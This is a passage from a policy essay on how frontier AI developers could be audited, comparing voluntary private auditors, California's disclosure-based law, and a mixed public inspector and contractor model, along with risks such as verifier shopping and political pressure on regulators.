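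A voluntary agreement is moving faster. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have told the White House they will hire external auditors by 31 December, but that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the agreement does not define who may do the audits or what independence means, so two companies could meet the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the agreement does leave these terms undefined.

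The main danger is that developers will choose the least demanding verifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay verifiers through a fund rather than directly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Legal protection for certified developers increases that risk, because a weak certificate could leave accident victims worse off than no certificate.

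### Government testing without approval powers

A second group wants the state to gather more information before it makes more decisions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's law on frontier AI, says that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, and may leave people unprotected if they wait. California lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect the law to produce evidence for better rules later.

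This is a good argument against detailed technical rules. It is weaker against ONR's system of permissions, because ONR also lets companies choose their methods. The two approaches differ mainly when the company and the checker disagree, or when the evidence is poor. In those cases, the release normally goes ahead under California's approach.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) favours more expertise in government under almost any system, since regulators need it to see where the technology is going, but notes that governments could abuse that expertise. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff of the American testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Public inspectors can face political pressure even though no company pays them,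 and the pressure would be stronger on a regulator that could block a release. Such a regulator would need legal protection for its decisions and should publish its reasons.

### A mix of inspectors and contractors

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing systems and found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves when information is sensitive, claims are expensive to verify, the risks are uncertain and people outside the industry could be seriously harmed. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could examine a company's management and security and run standard tests, under public supervision. The study did not measure which division of work between public and private auditors prevents more accidents.

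Later proposals fit this division fairly well. Charnock and colleagues propose starting with private evaluators inside the companies and eventually sending serious unresolved concerns to a government body. That body would need the legal power to act on these concerns and inspectors who could understand them.

An AI regulator could begin with a mix of inspectors and contractors like ONR's, and hire outside teams for the slowest tests. It would still need enough staff to challenge those teams. Two inspectors in each of ten disciplines would make 20, a third of the middle estimate. If one resigned, the other would have to judge both the developer's argument and the contractor's advice alone.
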